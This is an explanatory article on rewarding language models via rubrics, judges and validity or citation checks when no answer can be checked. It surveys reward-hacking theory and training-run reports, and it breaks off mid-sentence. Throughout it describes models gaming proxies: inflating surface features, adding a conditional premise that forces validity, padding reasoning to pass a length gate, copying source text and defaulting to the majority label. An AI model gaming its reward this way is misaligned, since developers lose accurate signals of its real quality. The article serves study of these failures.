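# Proxy Rewards for Tasks Without a Checkable Answer: Do They Teach Reasoning or Its Appearance?

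## Training a language model when no answer can be checked

Reinforcement learning trains a language model by scoring what it writes. Developers give the model a task, let it produce several attempts, score each one, and adjust the model to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The method works best in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer. Developers also apply it to essays, arguments, research proposals and long reports, which have no such check. For these they use a proxy reward, a computable score that stands in for the quality they want. It may be a count of supported citations, a measure of novelty, or a score from another language model that checks the text against a list of criteria. Training on such scores might improve the reasoning in a model's texts, or it might improve only the features that make them look well reasoned.

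### How a score changes a model

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a program draws one according to those probabilities, so the same prompt can lead to many different texts. Researchers call the model being trained the policy. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the basic loop: the policy generates completions to a set of prompts, a scoring model gives each a rating, called the reward, and an optimizer makes small changes to the policy's weights in response. The model is given no correct text to copy at this stage. Training can only change how often the policy produces what it already produces occasionally, so if none of its sampled essays contains a good objection, training has none to reinforce.

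A reward of 0.5 means little by itself, since it may be excellent for one prompt and poor for another. An older algorithm, proximal policy optimization, handles this by training a second network, usually about as large as the policy, to predict what score to expect. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training models for mathematics, introduced a cheaper method called Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. It drops the second network and compares each text with other attempts at the same prompt. The result of the comparison is the text's advantage:

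advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the policy writes four essays on one question and they score 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1. The mean is 0.5, so their differences from the mean are +0.4, 0, 0 and −0.4. The squared differences average 0.08, and the square root of that, about 0.283, is the standard deviation. Dividing each difference by the standard deviation gives advantages of about +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. (Software that divides the sum of squares by three instead of four gives ±1.22 for the first and last essays, which doesn't change the order.) The update then raises the probability of the tokens in the first essay and lowers it for those in the fourth, while the middle two have no effect in either direction. To keep the steps small, training caps what a single update can gain by shifting a token's probability and penalizes the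 policy for drifting away from a reference copy of the model.

In the basic version of GRPO, every token in an essay receives the same advantage. If the highest-scoring essay had a sharp argument and six subheadings, the update reinforces both, and only comparison over many groups can separate the feature that earned the score from the one that happened to accompany it. Dividing by the standard deviation also removes the absolute size of the score differences. Four essays with scores of 0.54, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.46 receive exactly the advantages computed above, so a gap of a few hundredths, perhaps due to one extra citation, can produce the same advantages as a gap between a good essay and a bad one.

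When all the scores in a group are identical, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that group. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) addresses this problem in experiments with groups of eight. The runs with a fine-grained reward replace such groups with fresh samples, while a control run with an all-or-nothing reward keeps them to make the stall in learning visible. Developers therefore have a practical reason to prefer fine-grained scores, whether or not the finer distinctions measure anything useful.

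### Tasks with an answer key and tasks without one

A verifiable task is one whose answer a program can mark right or wrong. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes the standard method. The model must put its final answer to a mathematics problem in a fixed place, such as a box, and a simple rule checks whether it is correct. A second reward of equal weight enforces the format. DeepSeek deliberately avoided learned scoring models for these tasks because it had observed that they are prone to reward hacking in large training runs. Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward while the quality it stands for stalls or falls. A rule that checks only the final answer ensures that the rewarded number is correct, but it can also reward muddled working that leads to that number.

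Non-verifiable tasks have no accepted answer and no mechanical check. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey of reward design, counts commonsense reasoning and ethical deliberation among them. It points out that without a reference answer, a scoring model cannot tell a plausible fabricated step from a valid one from the text alone.

Philosophy is the clearest case. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) roughly defines a conceptual question as one where we have no realistic access to the true answer and no widely accepted method for finding it, but can still make progress by considering arguments. Whether utilitarianism is the best moral theory is an example. Questions like whether a chemical compound can cause cancer do not count, however hard they are to answer. Agreement among philosophers cannot serve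 as an answer key for conceptual questions. As Carlsmith observes in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, one can track where consensus forms in ethics, but whether the consensus is right is a different question. Forecasting is easier to grade because old or short-range predictions can be checked today, even though predictions about next year cannot.

Even a list of true conclusions would not be enough to grade philosophical prose, because two good essays can reach opposite conclusions and a bad essay can reach a true one by luck. A reader can assess the argument instead. Cooper and colleagues give the example of Alice, who proposes utilitarianism, and Bob, who replies that the theory breaks down when utilities are infinite. Bob's objection is sensible if Alice has not addressed infinite utilities, but nearly irrelevant if she has restricted the theory to finite cases. A reader can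 judge this without knowing whether utilitarianism is true.

A reward can therefore score arguments without scoring conclusions. But judging arguments takes competent readers a long time. When Cooper and colleagues had experts rate critiques (short texts that argue against a stated position), even a short pair of position and critique took about 5 to 15 minutes. A training run may use 20,000 prompts with 16 sampled texts for each. At five minutes a text, reading them all once would take experts nearly 27,000 hours, so developers use a machine to do the reading.

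Demand for models that reason well about such questions comes partly from alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems behave as people intend. In *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, a joint project of the research organization Redwood Research and the AI company Anthropic, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) argue that much of the work of reducing risks from advanced AI lacks practical empirical feedback and depends on argument. Examples are reasoning about how to govern AI and how to avoid catastrophic failures of cooperation between AI systems. If models could do this work at expert level, they might produce far more than people do unaided, so it matters a lot whether they gain this skill before they gain dangerous capabilities. Ordinary training works against that order because it favours tasks with plentiful data and reliable feedback.

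Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, adds a reason specific to philosophy. AI systems will have to apply human concepts, such as manipulation, to cases that no human has considered. A system far better than people at predicting human responses will constantly have to decide which ways of influencing people are acceptable, and it may be unable to ask them without influencing the answer. Carlsmith expects sufficiently advanced systems to become capable of good philosophy more or less by default, but thinks getting them to actually do it will be harder. A reward based on how an argument looks would be poorly suited to that.

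### Judges and rubrics

The older solution for open-ended tasks is to collect many pairs of answers, have people choose the better one in each, and train a reward model to predict their choices. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *Rubrics as Rewards* that such models tend to base their scores on response length, formatting quirks and the annotators' biases. A cheaper option is a judge (some papers say "verifier"), which is a language model that receives a text and instructions for scoring it. Judges have biases too. In *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*, Wolfe lists several, including preferences for longer responses and for the judge's own outputs, and adds that judges have difficulty evaluating answers to problems they cannot solve themselves. This last weakness could affect almost every philosophy prompt.

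A rubric is meant to constrain the judge by giving it a list of weighted criteria, written for one prompt, to mark as met or not met. Gunjal and colleagues had a language model write 7 to 20 criteria for each of their medical and scientific prompts. Training on the resulting scores gave better benchmark results than training on a judge's single overall mark. They treat checking a mathematical answer as a rubric with one criterion. However, the model that wrote their rubrics worked from a reference answer to each prompt. A philosophical essay has no reference answer, so whoever writes its rubric is likely to fall back on what good essays usually contain.

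Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compute the reward as follows. Desired criteria carry positive weights and undesired ones negative weights, and the formula uses the size of each weight without its sign:

reward = (weights of desired criteria met + weights of undesired criteria avoided) ÷ total of all weights

The result always lies between 0 and 1, and GRPO turns it into an advantage as before.

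An invented rubric grades essays on the prompt "Should one keep a promise when breaking it would do slightly more good?" Two essays both answer yes, because promises sustain trust and people plan their lives around that trust. Essay A mentions Kant in passing, then gives its objection and reply: "Some would say that consequences matter more, but as shown above, trust is too important to give up." Essay B names no philosopher. Its objection concerns a promise made in private to a dying friend. Nobody else will learn whether the survivor kept it, so no trust is at stake, and the essay's own argument gives no reason to keep it. Essay B replies that the friend relied on the promise while alive, and concedes that its case now rests mainly on reliance rather than trust.

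| Criterion | Weight | Essay A | Essay B |
|---|---|---|---|
| States a clear thesis at the start | 3 | met | met |
| Gives an explicit argument for the thesis | 4 | met | met |
| Raises an objection and replies to it | 5 | met | met |
| Discusses at least one relevant philosopher | 2 | met | not met |
| Contradicts itself | −4 | avoided | avoided |
| Misreports a philosopher's view | −2 | avoided | avoided |
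| Reward | | 20 ÷ 20 = 1.0 | 18 ÷ 20 = 0.9 |

The objection in Essay A denies the thesis without giving a reason, and the reply only repeats the thesis. Essay A still earns all five points, and even a careful judge could hardly refuse them, because the text does raise an objection and reply to it. If the other two essays in the group also score 1.0, Essay B gets an advantage of about −1.73 and the other three get +0.58 each. The update then makes the model less likely to write Essay B, which is the best of the four.

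Other versions of the formula would not help here. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) sets out a common variant that subtracts the weight of each error, divides by the positive weights alone and limits the result to between 0 and 1. A blank page earns 0.3 under the first formula because it contains no contradictions and misreports no one, and the variant corrects this by giving it 0. But Essay A still gets 1.0 and Essay B about 0.86. Both versions also let success on some criteria make up for failure on others, so an essay that raises no objection can recover much of the lost score by meeting easy criteria.

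One could tighten the third criterion to require that the objection attack a premise of the argument. The judge would then have to follow the argument, and a judge that only looks for a passage on the right topic would still give Essay A credit. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) tries to prevent this kind of failure by instructing rubric-writing models to produce criteria that a policy cannot easily satisfy with templates, keyword stuffing, excessive length or superficial coverage. The instruction is sensible, but the models may still write criteria that can be satisfied in these ways.

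Developers also use these methods on large models. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) covers a released model whose larger version has 1.6 trillion parameters. In one stage of training, DeepSeek uses GRPO and scores easily verified tasks with rules and test cases. For other tasks, it uses rubric-guided data and has the policy itself act as the judge, training it to evaluate and write at the same time. The report calls the resulting scores highly robust, but models used as judges are known to score their own outputs higher, so outside confirmation would be useful.

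### Surface features and substance

A surface feature is a property that a grader can detect without checking whether the content is true or the argument works. Examples include length, headings, the number of citations and a paragraph that opens with "one might object". Substance is what holds up when checked: true premises, real support for the conclusion, objections that bear on the argument, and accurately cited sources. Both essays on promising have the surface feature of an objection, but only Essay B's objection has substance.

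Rubric authors have reason to reward surface features, since headings help readers and people who think carefully about a question usually discuss objections. A policy may also improve in both respects, learning to write longer essays that are better argued. A rising training score doesn't show whether the surface features, the reasoning or both have improved, because the rubric above gives full marks in each case. The evidence on this question comes from theory, reports of training runs, experiments that compare the reward with independent judgments or alter it to block surface gains, studies of released models and human readers, and tests of judges and of trained models.

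## Theory: why a reward that tracks quality can stop tracking it

A rubric that rewards the usual features of good essays will probably give higher scores to the better essays among those a model writes before training. Theoretical work on reward hacking concerns whether this remains true once the model is trained to increase its score.

### When a proxy is safe to optimize

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a formal definition of reward hacking that compares policies. Write J_proxy(π) for the average proxy reward that a policy π earns and J_true(π) for its average true reward, meaning the quality that the proxy stands for. The two rewards are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

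J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

A proxy is hackable over a set of policies if the set contains a pair, π and π′, such that moving from π to π′ raises the proxy and lowers true reward. If the set contains no such pair, the proxy is unhackable, and training that raises it cannot lower true reward.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to the owner. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot must either always clean a room or never clean it, but becomes hackable if the robot can clean a room some of the time. Suppose one policy cleans only the attic, on half of all days, and another cleans the attic on 40 percent of days and the kitchen every day. The first policy scores higher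 on the proxy, 0.5 to 0.4, but it is worth only 0.5 to the owner, while the second is worth 1.4.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this is general. If the set of policies includes every small adjustment to some policy's probabilities, an unhackable proxy must either give all policies the same score or rank them exactly as the true reward does. This result applies to language models, since training changes the probabilities of texts in small steps. For finite sets of policies, the same paper proves that a useful unhackable proxy exists even without an identical ranking. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a technical condition missing from that theorem. The theorem applies to a developer who only chooses among a few checkpoints (saved copies of a model), but it doesn't identify which proxy to use.

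Almost any rubric for essays is therefore hackable, but training may never reach the policies that make it so. The definition counts even pairs in which the better policy has a low proxy reward and training would be unlikely to find it. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, consider it too strict. They require only that a proxy correlate with true reward on the outputs of a starting policy, and they say that hacking occurs when optimization leaves true reward lower than it was at the start. By that standard, a run in which quality stalls would not count. For essays, the looser usage, which includes stalls, is more helpful, because an essay with more headings and the same argument may be no worse, but its higher score is still misleading.

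### What a correlation leaves out

In one case, Laidlaw and colleagues study a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers. The designer wants short commutes and rewards average speed, which goes with short commutes under ordinary driving. After training, the self-driving cars blocked the on-ramps, so traffic on the highway sped up while the cars stuck behind them never got anywhere. The original correlation was real, but it came from the behavior of human drivers, who rarely block on-ramps.

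A correlation between a rubric score and expert ratings has the same limitation. It describes the texts the model usually writes before training, and training makes previously rare texts common.

A small example makes this precise. Let every text have a quality Q and an amount of surface S, which are independent standard normal variables. The average text has 0 of each, and about two thirds of texts lie within 1 of the average on either measure. The grader cannot separate them and rewards their sum:

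P = Q + S

The text's true value is its quality minus a cost that grows with the square of S:

V = Q − 0.2S²

A few headings cost the reader almost nothing, but a great many bury the argument. (Negative values of S also cost something, as when an essay has no paragraph breaks.)

Since Q and S vary equally and count equally, texts with reward P have on average P/2 of each. Individual texts scatter around that average with a variance of ½. The mean of a square equals the square of the mean plus the variance, so S² averages P²/4 + ½, and

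expected V = P/2 − 0.2(P²/4 + ½) = P/2 − 0.05P² − 0.1

| Reward P | Average Q | Average S | Average cost of surface | Expected V | Expected V if surface costs nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1.35 | 1.15 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 4 | 4 | 3.3 | 0.7 | 4 |
| 10 | 5 | 5 | 5.1 | −0.1 | 5 |

Each extra point of reward adds half a point of quality, but the harm from surface grows at an increasing rate. Value peaks at 1.15 when P = 5, where the harm starts to grow faster than quality. At P = 10, value is back to −0.1, the same as at P = 0. Quality keeps rising in this example, so the texts at P = 10 contain better reasoning than those at P = 5, but they have so much surface that readers are worse off.

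Across ordinary texts, reward and value correlate at about 0.68. Only about one in 5,000 of them has a reward of 5 or more. A developer who compared the reward with expert ratings of a few hundred essays would almost certainly see only the rising part of the curve.

Now suppose that surface does not reduce value, so that V = Q. Expected value is then P/2, which rises with the reward without limit, although the reward overstates the progress by a factor of two. The correlation between reward and value on ordinary texts is 0.71, so measuring it would hardly distinguish this harmless proxy from the harmful one.

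An imperfect proxy therefore does not necessarily lead to hacking. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives an even simpler example, a proxy that exceeds the true reward by the same constant for every text. This proxy ranks all texts correctly, and GRPO removes the constant when it subtracts the group mean.

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) give general conditions for both outcomes. They treat the proxy as true value plus an error. If the error is independent of value and both are light-tailed, meaning that extreme cases become rare at least exponentially fast, stronger optimization can raise value without limit, provided value has no ceiling. If the error is heavy-tailed, a policy can get an enormous average reward from a few texts with huge errors and be no better than the starting model. The reward models they examined looked light-tailed,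 and a rubric score between 0 and 1 can't contain huge errors. Independence is less plausible, because the same headings can inflate the reward and reduce the value, as in the example. Kwa and colleagues think this kind of dependence explains why true reward fell in the best-known experiments on the subject.

### Overoptimization curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) ran those experiments at OpenAI for *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human ratings would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of texts. The researchers used most of the labels to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, then optimized against the proxies and tracked the gold score. They optimized with both reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling,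 in which a model writes n texts and a program keeps the one with the highest proxy score. With both methods, the gold score rose and then fell while the proxy score kept rising.

They measured the amount of optimization by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the optimized policy and the starting one. To compute it, one takes the texts that the new policy writes and averages the logarithm of how many times more probable each has become. With d as the square root of this divergence, the gains in gold score fitted two formulas:

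best-of-n: gain = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gain = d(α − β log d)

Here α determines the early improvement and β the decline. The best-of-n formula, derived from data up to n = 1,000, correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxy models and more training data led to higher gold scores.

The Q and S example gives the best-of-n formula exactly if we optimize by reweighting, which multiplies the probability of each text by e^(λP) and rescales. The averages of Q and S both move from 0 to λ, d equals λ, and value improves by d(1 − 0.2d). The β of 0.2 is the penalty on surface. Without that penalty, β would be zero and the curve would never turn down.

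Gao and colleagues reason similarly about their own curves. They argue that independent noise in the proxy would slow the rise in gold score but could not reverse it, and they attribute the fall mainly to texts unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in its training data, a proxy may keep rewarding length well past the point where length helps.

These results are from 2022 and used models of the GPT-3 generation. The gold score is also a model's output, so the curves would not show a flaw that the gold model shares with its proxies. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that learn from preference pairs without a separate reward model. In those experiments, smaller models relied more heavily on simple features such as length.

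Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) showed in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* that, as n increases in best-of-n, true reward can rise and then fall, rise throughout, fall throughout, or fall and then rise. The curve can have more turns if average quality goes up and down repeatedly as the proxy score increases. A developer who sees quality improve early in a run therefore can't infer the rest of the curve.

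More preference data helps, but slowly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) derive a limit on the true gain from optimizing a proxy. The limit grows roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons used to build the proxy. Under this scaling, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit by only about 40 percent. In their experiments, where a 70-billion-parameter model supplied the gold scores, peak gains closely fitted the predicted form. However, they selected and reweighted sampled texts rather than training a policy.

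### Errors among the highest-scoring texts

*Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues that a proxy's accuracy on the texts it scores highest matters more than its overall accuracy. The argument starts from the same reweighting by e^(λ × reward), the ideal result of training that maximizes reward minus a penalty for KL divergence. A weaker penalty means a larger λ. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and λ is 10, the top tenth of the original texts makes up 63 percent of what the trained policy writes, and the bottom half makes up less than 1 percent. The proxy's mistakes on texts it scores low therefore hardly matter, because the trained policy rarely writes them.

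If a proxy ranks the worse half of all texts correctly and the better half in reverse order, it gives its highest score to a text of middling quality. Strong optimization then ends at that text, which is no better than the starting policy's average. If the proxy instead reverses the worse half and ranks the better half correctly, strong optimization ends at the best text. Zhang and colleagues calculate that a proxy which ranks only the top 10 percent correctly comes close to ideal performance at moderate KL divergence. Khalaf and colleagues tested the effect of errors at the top with sampled texts. They made the proxy equal to true reward except among the highest-scoring responses, where a higher proxy score meant lower true reward, and the true reward from best-of-n still declined.

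*Chasing the Tail* proves its theorem for a proxy that depends only on true quality, so two equally good texts always get the same reward. A proxy that also rewards surface features violates this assumption. In the Q and S example, a reward of 5 can come from brilliant reasoning in plain prose or from ordinary reasoning with strong surface features. The calculation about the top 10 percent therefore doesn't apply directly to essays. The reweighting still applies, and it implies that a rubric should above all separate very good essays from those that merely meet every criterion.

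Rubrics appear to be weakest at telling strong answers apart. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write rubrics from prompts alone, then checked how often the rubric scores favored the same answer GPT-4.1 chose when comparing two directly. They agreed on 66.2 percent of pairs from a weaker model and 40.3 percent of pairs from a stronger one. Ties counted as errors, so the lower figure may partly reflect good answers that met all the same criteria. Adding criteria that distinguish between strong answers raised agreement on the stronger pairs to 49.2 percent at best and delayed the decline in quality during long training runs. Since GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the answers, these figures measure how well the rubrics capture its preferences, and an expert might disagree with both the rubrics and the preferences.

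### Which features, and how soon

We can't predict from these results which surface features a particular reward will favour. In the example, S is a single number, but a real essay has many features that a judge might credit. Which ones training reinforces depends on the rubric, the judge and what the policy already writes occasionally. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), a paper on best-of-n sampling, calls it intractable to list every possible hacking strategy.

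The point where value peaks is just as hard to derive. If the standard deviation of S in the example is 3 instead of 1, surface accounts for nine tenths of every extra point of reward, and value peaks at a reward of about 0.3 instead of 5. A spread like this is plausible for a model that can easily add headings but rarely finds a better objection. To locate the peak in advance, a developer would have to know how much quality and surface vary in the model's essays and how much surface reduces the essays' value to readers.

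In programming, where some kinds of hacking are easy to detect, researchers have predicted when hacking will become common during training. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) trained models on coding problems with known loopholes and recorded the step at which at least half of the sampled solutions exploited one. A higher rate of exploitation before training did not necessarily mean an earlier step. A simulator they fitted to ten runs of a smaller model predicted the typical step for a larger model with an error of 11.3 percent. The simulator needs a detector that labels each solution as correct, hacking or neither, and no reliable detector of that kind exists for philosophical essays.

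## Reports from training runs that reward argument structure, citations and novelty

Without such a detector, developers who train models on arguments, reports and research ideas must watch the scores, read samples and describe what they find. Their accounts cover three kinds of proxy: the structure of an argument, how well its citations support it, and the novelty of an idea. Most describe one training run, or a few, without a matching run that used a different reward. One documented case is enough to show that a failure occurs, but it is much weaker evidence about the cause. If a model's texts improve, the cause may be the reward, the examples the model imitated beforehand, or practice with the output format. These accounts also cannot show that a reward is safe, because developers read only some of the samples and may miss an exploit.

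### Valid argument form

An argument is deductively valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. A program can check validity once someone has written the argument in logical notation, so validity is about the closest thing philosophy has to a checkable answer. Betz (2025), in *Argunauts Training Phase III*, used validity to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to analyse arguments in other people's texts. The model learns to mark the claims in a passage, map which claims support or attack which, restate an argument as numbered premises and a conclusion, and translate the result into logic. Ten further tasks combine these four or build one on another.

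About 40 checks are pass or fail. They test, for instance, whether a map follows the rules of Argdown (a plain-text notation for arguments), whether the logical formulas are well formed, whether the conclusion follows, and whether every premise is needed. Another 40 "virtue" scores measure qualities beyond strict correctness, such as how short a map's labels are, how well the premises fit the source text, and how many support and attack relations the map contains.

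Betz doesn't combine these results into a single number. The training method, direct preference optimization, takes pairs of answers to one prompt and makes the better answer more likely. A program pairs answers that pass a check with answers that fail it, and it also reuses the failures. If the model answers 65 to "8 × 7", the program can write a new prompt that asks for the digits of the answer to be swapped, and for that prompt 65 is the better answer. Betz hopes such pairs show the model why one answer beat another, so that it does not learn too broad a lesson from a partial check. Betz did not test this with a run that left them out.

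One of the exercises is a passage about Super PACs, American political committees that can raise unlimited sums for election campaigns. The informal restatement has two premises and a conclusion. The logical version needs a third premise:

1. Super PACs are reshaping the election system. ∃x (Rxa & Fx)
2. Super PACs give their contributors much more power to choose suitable candidates. ∀x (Fx → Gx)
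3. If organizations that give their contributors such power are reshaping the election system, then organized moneyed interests are gaining power in it. ∃x (Rxa & Gx) → Ha
4. Therefore, organized moneyed interests are gaining power in the election system. Ha

Here a is the election system, Rxa means that x is reshaping it, Fx that x is a Super PAC, and Gx that x gives its contributors more power. By premise 1, some Super PAC is reshaping the system. By premise 2, that Super PAC gives its contributors more power. The "if" part of premise 3 is therefore true, and the conclusion follows, so the argument passes the check for validity. It also passes the check for irrelevant premises, because it needs all three.

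The conclusion does not follow without premise 3, because contributors to Super PACs might gain power while some other change, such as stricter lobbying rules, reduces the power of moneyed interests by more than that gain. The dispute is over whether this is happening, and premise 3 is just an assertion that the conclusion holds anyway. Readers who accept the first two premises but doubt the conclusion will doubt premise 3 for the same reasons, and the argument contains nothing to change their minds.

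The same move works for any premises and any conclusion. Adding the premise "if all the other premises are true, then so is the conclusion" makes the argument valid. For example, "Paris is in France" and "if Paris is in France, promises never bind" together imply that promises never bind. Neither premise is redundant, so this argument also passes both checks.

The extra premise is legitimate in Betz's exercises because the task is to bring out what the passage assumes, and a good reconstruction shows readers exactly where they can disagree. But using validity to measure an argument's quality is a problem, because a policy rewarded for validity in its own essays could learn to add a conditional of this kind to every argument.

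The program tests formulas, but none of the checks that Betz names for this task tests whether a formula fairly translates the sentence beside it. A model could attach the formulas p, p → q and q to any three sentences. The combined tasks make this harder, since the map, the marked-up passage and the reconstruction must agree with one another, but all three could share the same misreading. The score for dense maps has a more obvious weakness, because a model can raise it by drawing relations that the passage does not contain.

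Betz warns that this approach risks reward hacking. The reported results are mostly encouraging. On exercises kept out of training, the model went from no success at restating arguments informally to some success by about the fourth of 128 epochs (rounds of training), and it began to produce valid logical versions around the twentieth. Around the fortieth it learned, though less well, to make maps that agree with its own marked-up passages. It never learned some of the harder combinations. These scores come from the same kind of checks that supplied the training signal, so they show only that the model got better at passing such checks. That surely takes some skill, because a model can't write a valid derivation through formatting alone.

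A conversation with the trained model was less encouraging. Betz gave it a passage arguing that school uniforms deter crime and make students safer. Most of its evidence is about crime, such as a 34 percent fall in reports of assault and battery in the schools of Long Beach, California. The model first replied that the passage contained no argument to map. After more prompting it gave three premises: 83 percent of teachers think a good uniform can prevent bullying, less bullying gives students a sense of belonging, and belonging is desirable. It used none of the crime figures, but concluded from these premises that uniforms deter crime and increase safety. When Betz asked for a premise linking a positive environment to safety, the model added that a positive school environment contributes to a safer one. The new premise states the missing link without supporting it, and the argument is still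 invalid because nothing in it connects safety in general to less crime.

Betz concludes that the better task scores did not carry over directly to chat, and suggests a final round of ordinary instruction training. The conclusion rests on a single conversation with a compressed development version of the model, and Betz does not show how the model would have replied before training. Practising on fixed task prompts may explain why the model at first declined to draw a map, but it is harder to explain the choice of premises that way.

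### The structure of whole essays

Essays usually explain, contrast and give examples as well as make deductions, and Kim, Ramachandran and colleagues (2026) reward these larger patterns in *Align to Structure*. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to write long essays, using two different rewards. For one reward, a much larger judge model rates each essay from 0 to 5 on logical flow, hierarchical organization and balance, and the reward is the average of the three scores. Kim and colleagues describe these scores as surface-level.

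The other reward depends on resemblance to human writing. A parser splits the essay into short units, roughly clauses, and labels how each relates to the others, for example as a cause, a contrast or an elaboration. A classifier trained on human and machine texts uses these patterns to estimate whether a person wrote the essay, and that estimate is the reward. Tokens in typically human patterns also earn a bonus. In the paper's example, the classifier's score is 0.85, and each such pattern earns a bonus of 0.5, split among its tokens. Two patterns therefore earn 1.0, more than the classifier's score for the whole essay.

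The parser can label a clause as a cause if the text presents it as one, so "Promises bind because Paris is in France" has the same structure as a good explanation. People also write many badly argued essays, and a classifier that recognizes human authorship would reward a policy for imitating those essays. The classifier receives the essay's text along with the pattern counts, so a policy might raise its score by changing its word choice but not its structure.

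A correction for length applies to these rewards:

adjusted score = score × [1 − α × (words missing ÷ words requested)]

If α is 1 and the prompt asks for 1,000 words, a 600-word essay keeps 60 percent of its score. A 1,500-word essay keeps its full score, since the formula counts only missing words. This is a sensible remedy for models that stop too early, but it doesn't penalize padding.

Kim and colleagues report that a model trained on human-like structure did better at essay writing and long-document summarization than both the standard model and a model trained on an ordinary preference reward. Few reports on these proxies include a comparison with another reward. Kim and colleagues emphasize improvements in clarity, coherence and overall quality, but an essay can be clear and coherent even if its main objection misses the point.

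### A composite reward for scientific argument

Korkmaz and del Rio Chanona (2025), in *Beyond Math, Code, and Logic*, tried to reward consistency and grounding more directly. Their models are small versions of Llama 3.2 that write out some reasoning and then an answer. The tasks include finding testable claims in grant abstracts, deciding whether a sentence is evidence for a claim, and writing rebuttals to peer reviewers. The reward has the form

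reward = (weighted sum of four scores) × gate

The answer score measures agreement with a reference answer. The faithfulness score comes from a model that estimates whether one statement follows from another, applied to the answer, the steps of the reasoning and the fit between them. The attribution score is the share of the reasoning's tokens that can be traced to the source text, and the format score covers the required layout. The gate is there to stop a model from earning a high reward through a correct answer alone:

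gate = σ(0.2 × (length of reasoning − τ)) × σ(8 × coverage)

Here σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z)), a curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals ½ at z = 0. The constant τ is a target length, and coverage measures how much the reasoning overlaps with the source.

If coverage is 0.5, a response whose reasoning is 10 units shorter than τ keeps about 12 percent of its score, and one whose reasoning is 10 units longer than τ keeps about 86 percent. Those 20 extra units of text multiply the reward by more than seven, regardless of their content. Overlap matters much less, since a response with no overlap still keeps half its score if its reasoning is long enough. A policy could satisfy both the gate and the attribution score by copying sentences from the source, and the faithfulness model would be unlikely to penalize them, since a copied sentence follows from its source.

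To see what each component contributed, the researchers trained the smallest model with all four scores and then again with one removed at a time. Removing the answer score did great damage. Removing the faithfulness score had a stranger effect:

| Task and measure | All four scores | Without faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Finding claims, accuracy | 84.75 | 99.00 |
| Finding claims, F1 | 82.48 | 95.43 |
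| Detecting evidence, accuracy | 71.00 | 99.50 |
| Detecting evidence, F1 | 43.23 | 33.25 |
| Classifying evidence, accuracy | 68.75 | 62.50 |
| Classifying evidence, F1 | 71.06 | 49.66 |
| Rebuttals, word overlap with a human rebuttal | 14.75 | 20.68 |

F1 combines the share of a model's positive verdicts that are right with the share of true cases it finds. It shows that the apparent success at detecting evidence is misleading. About 98 percent of the test items in that task are labelled "not enough information". A model that always gives this answer is nearly always right, but it scores zero on the other two labels, so its average F1 across all three is about 33. The model trained without the faithfulness score had evidently settled on that answer.

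The same explanation doesn't work for finding claims, where both measures rose. Korkmaz and del Rio Chanona suspect that without the demand for consistency, the model exploits weaknesses in the metrics, so they keep the faithfulness score. But the score may have rewarded something other than correct answers, in which case removing it would have let training improve the answers faster. The figures fit both explanations equally well. Someone would have to read the reasoning to decide between them, but the evaluation used only automatic metrics.

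The rebuttals show that those metrics may capture little. In one training example, a reviewer complains that a paper gives no reason to think its problem important. The reference rebuttal thanks the reviewer and promises to add a passage explaining the importance, but does not explain it. A policy rewarded for overlapping with such references can learn to make promises. Rebuttals also had about the same overlap scores when the researchers trained the model without written reasoning.

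### Supported citations

Many open-ended tasks ask for a report based on sources, and here a judge can compare each claim with the text that it cites. Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026), in *DR Tulu*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model to search the web and the scientific literature and write long reports. Its main reward is a rubric that changes during training. A separate citation reward combines two parts:

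citation reward = 0.6 × average F1 of the claims + 0.4 × format validity

Format validity is the share of cited source labels that match a snippet the model actually retrieved, so it catches an invented label. If the report cites nothing, this part is zero. For each claim, a judge also gives two marks:

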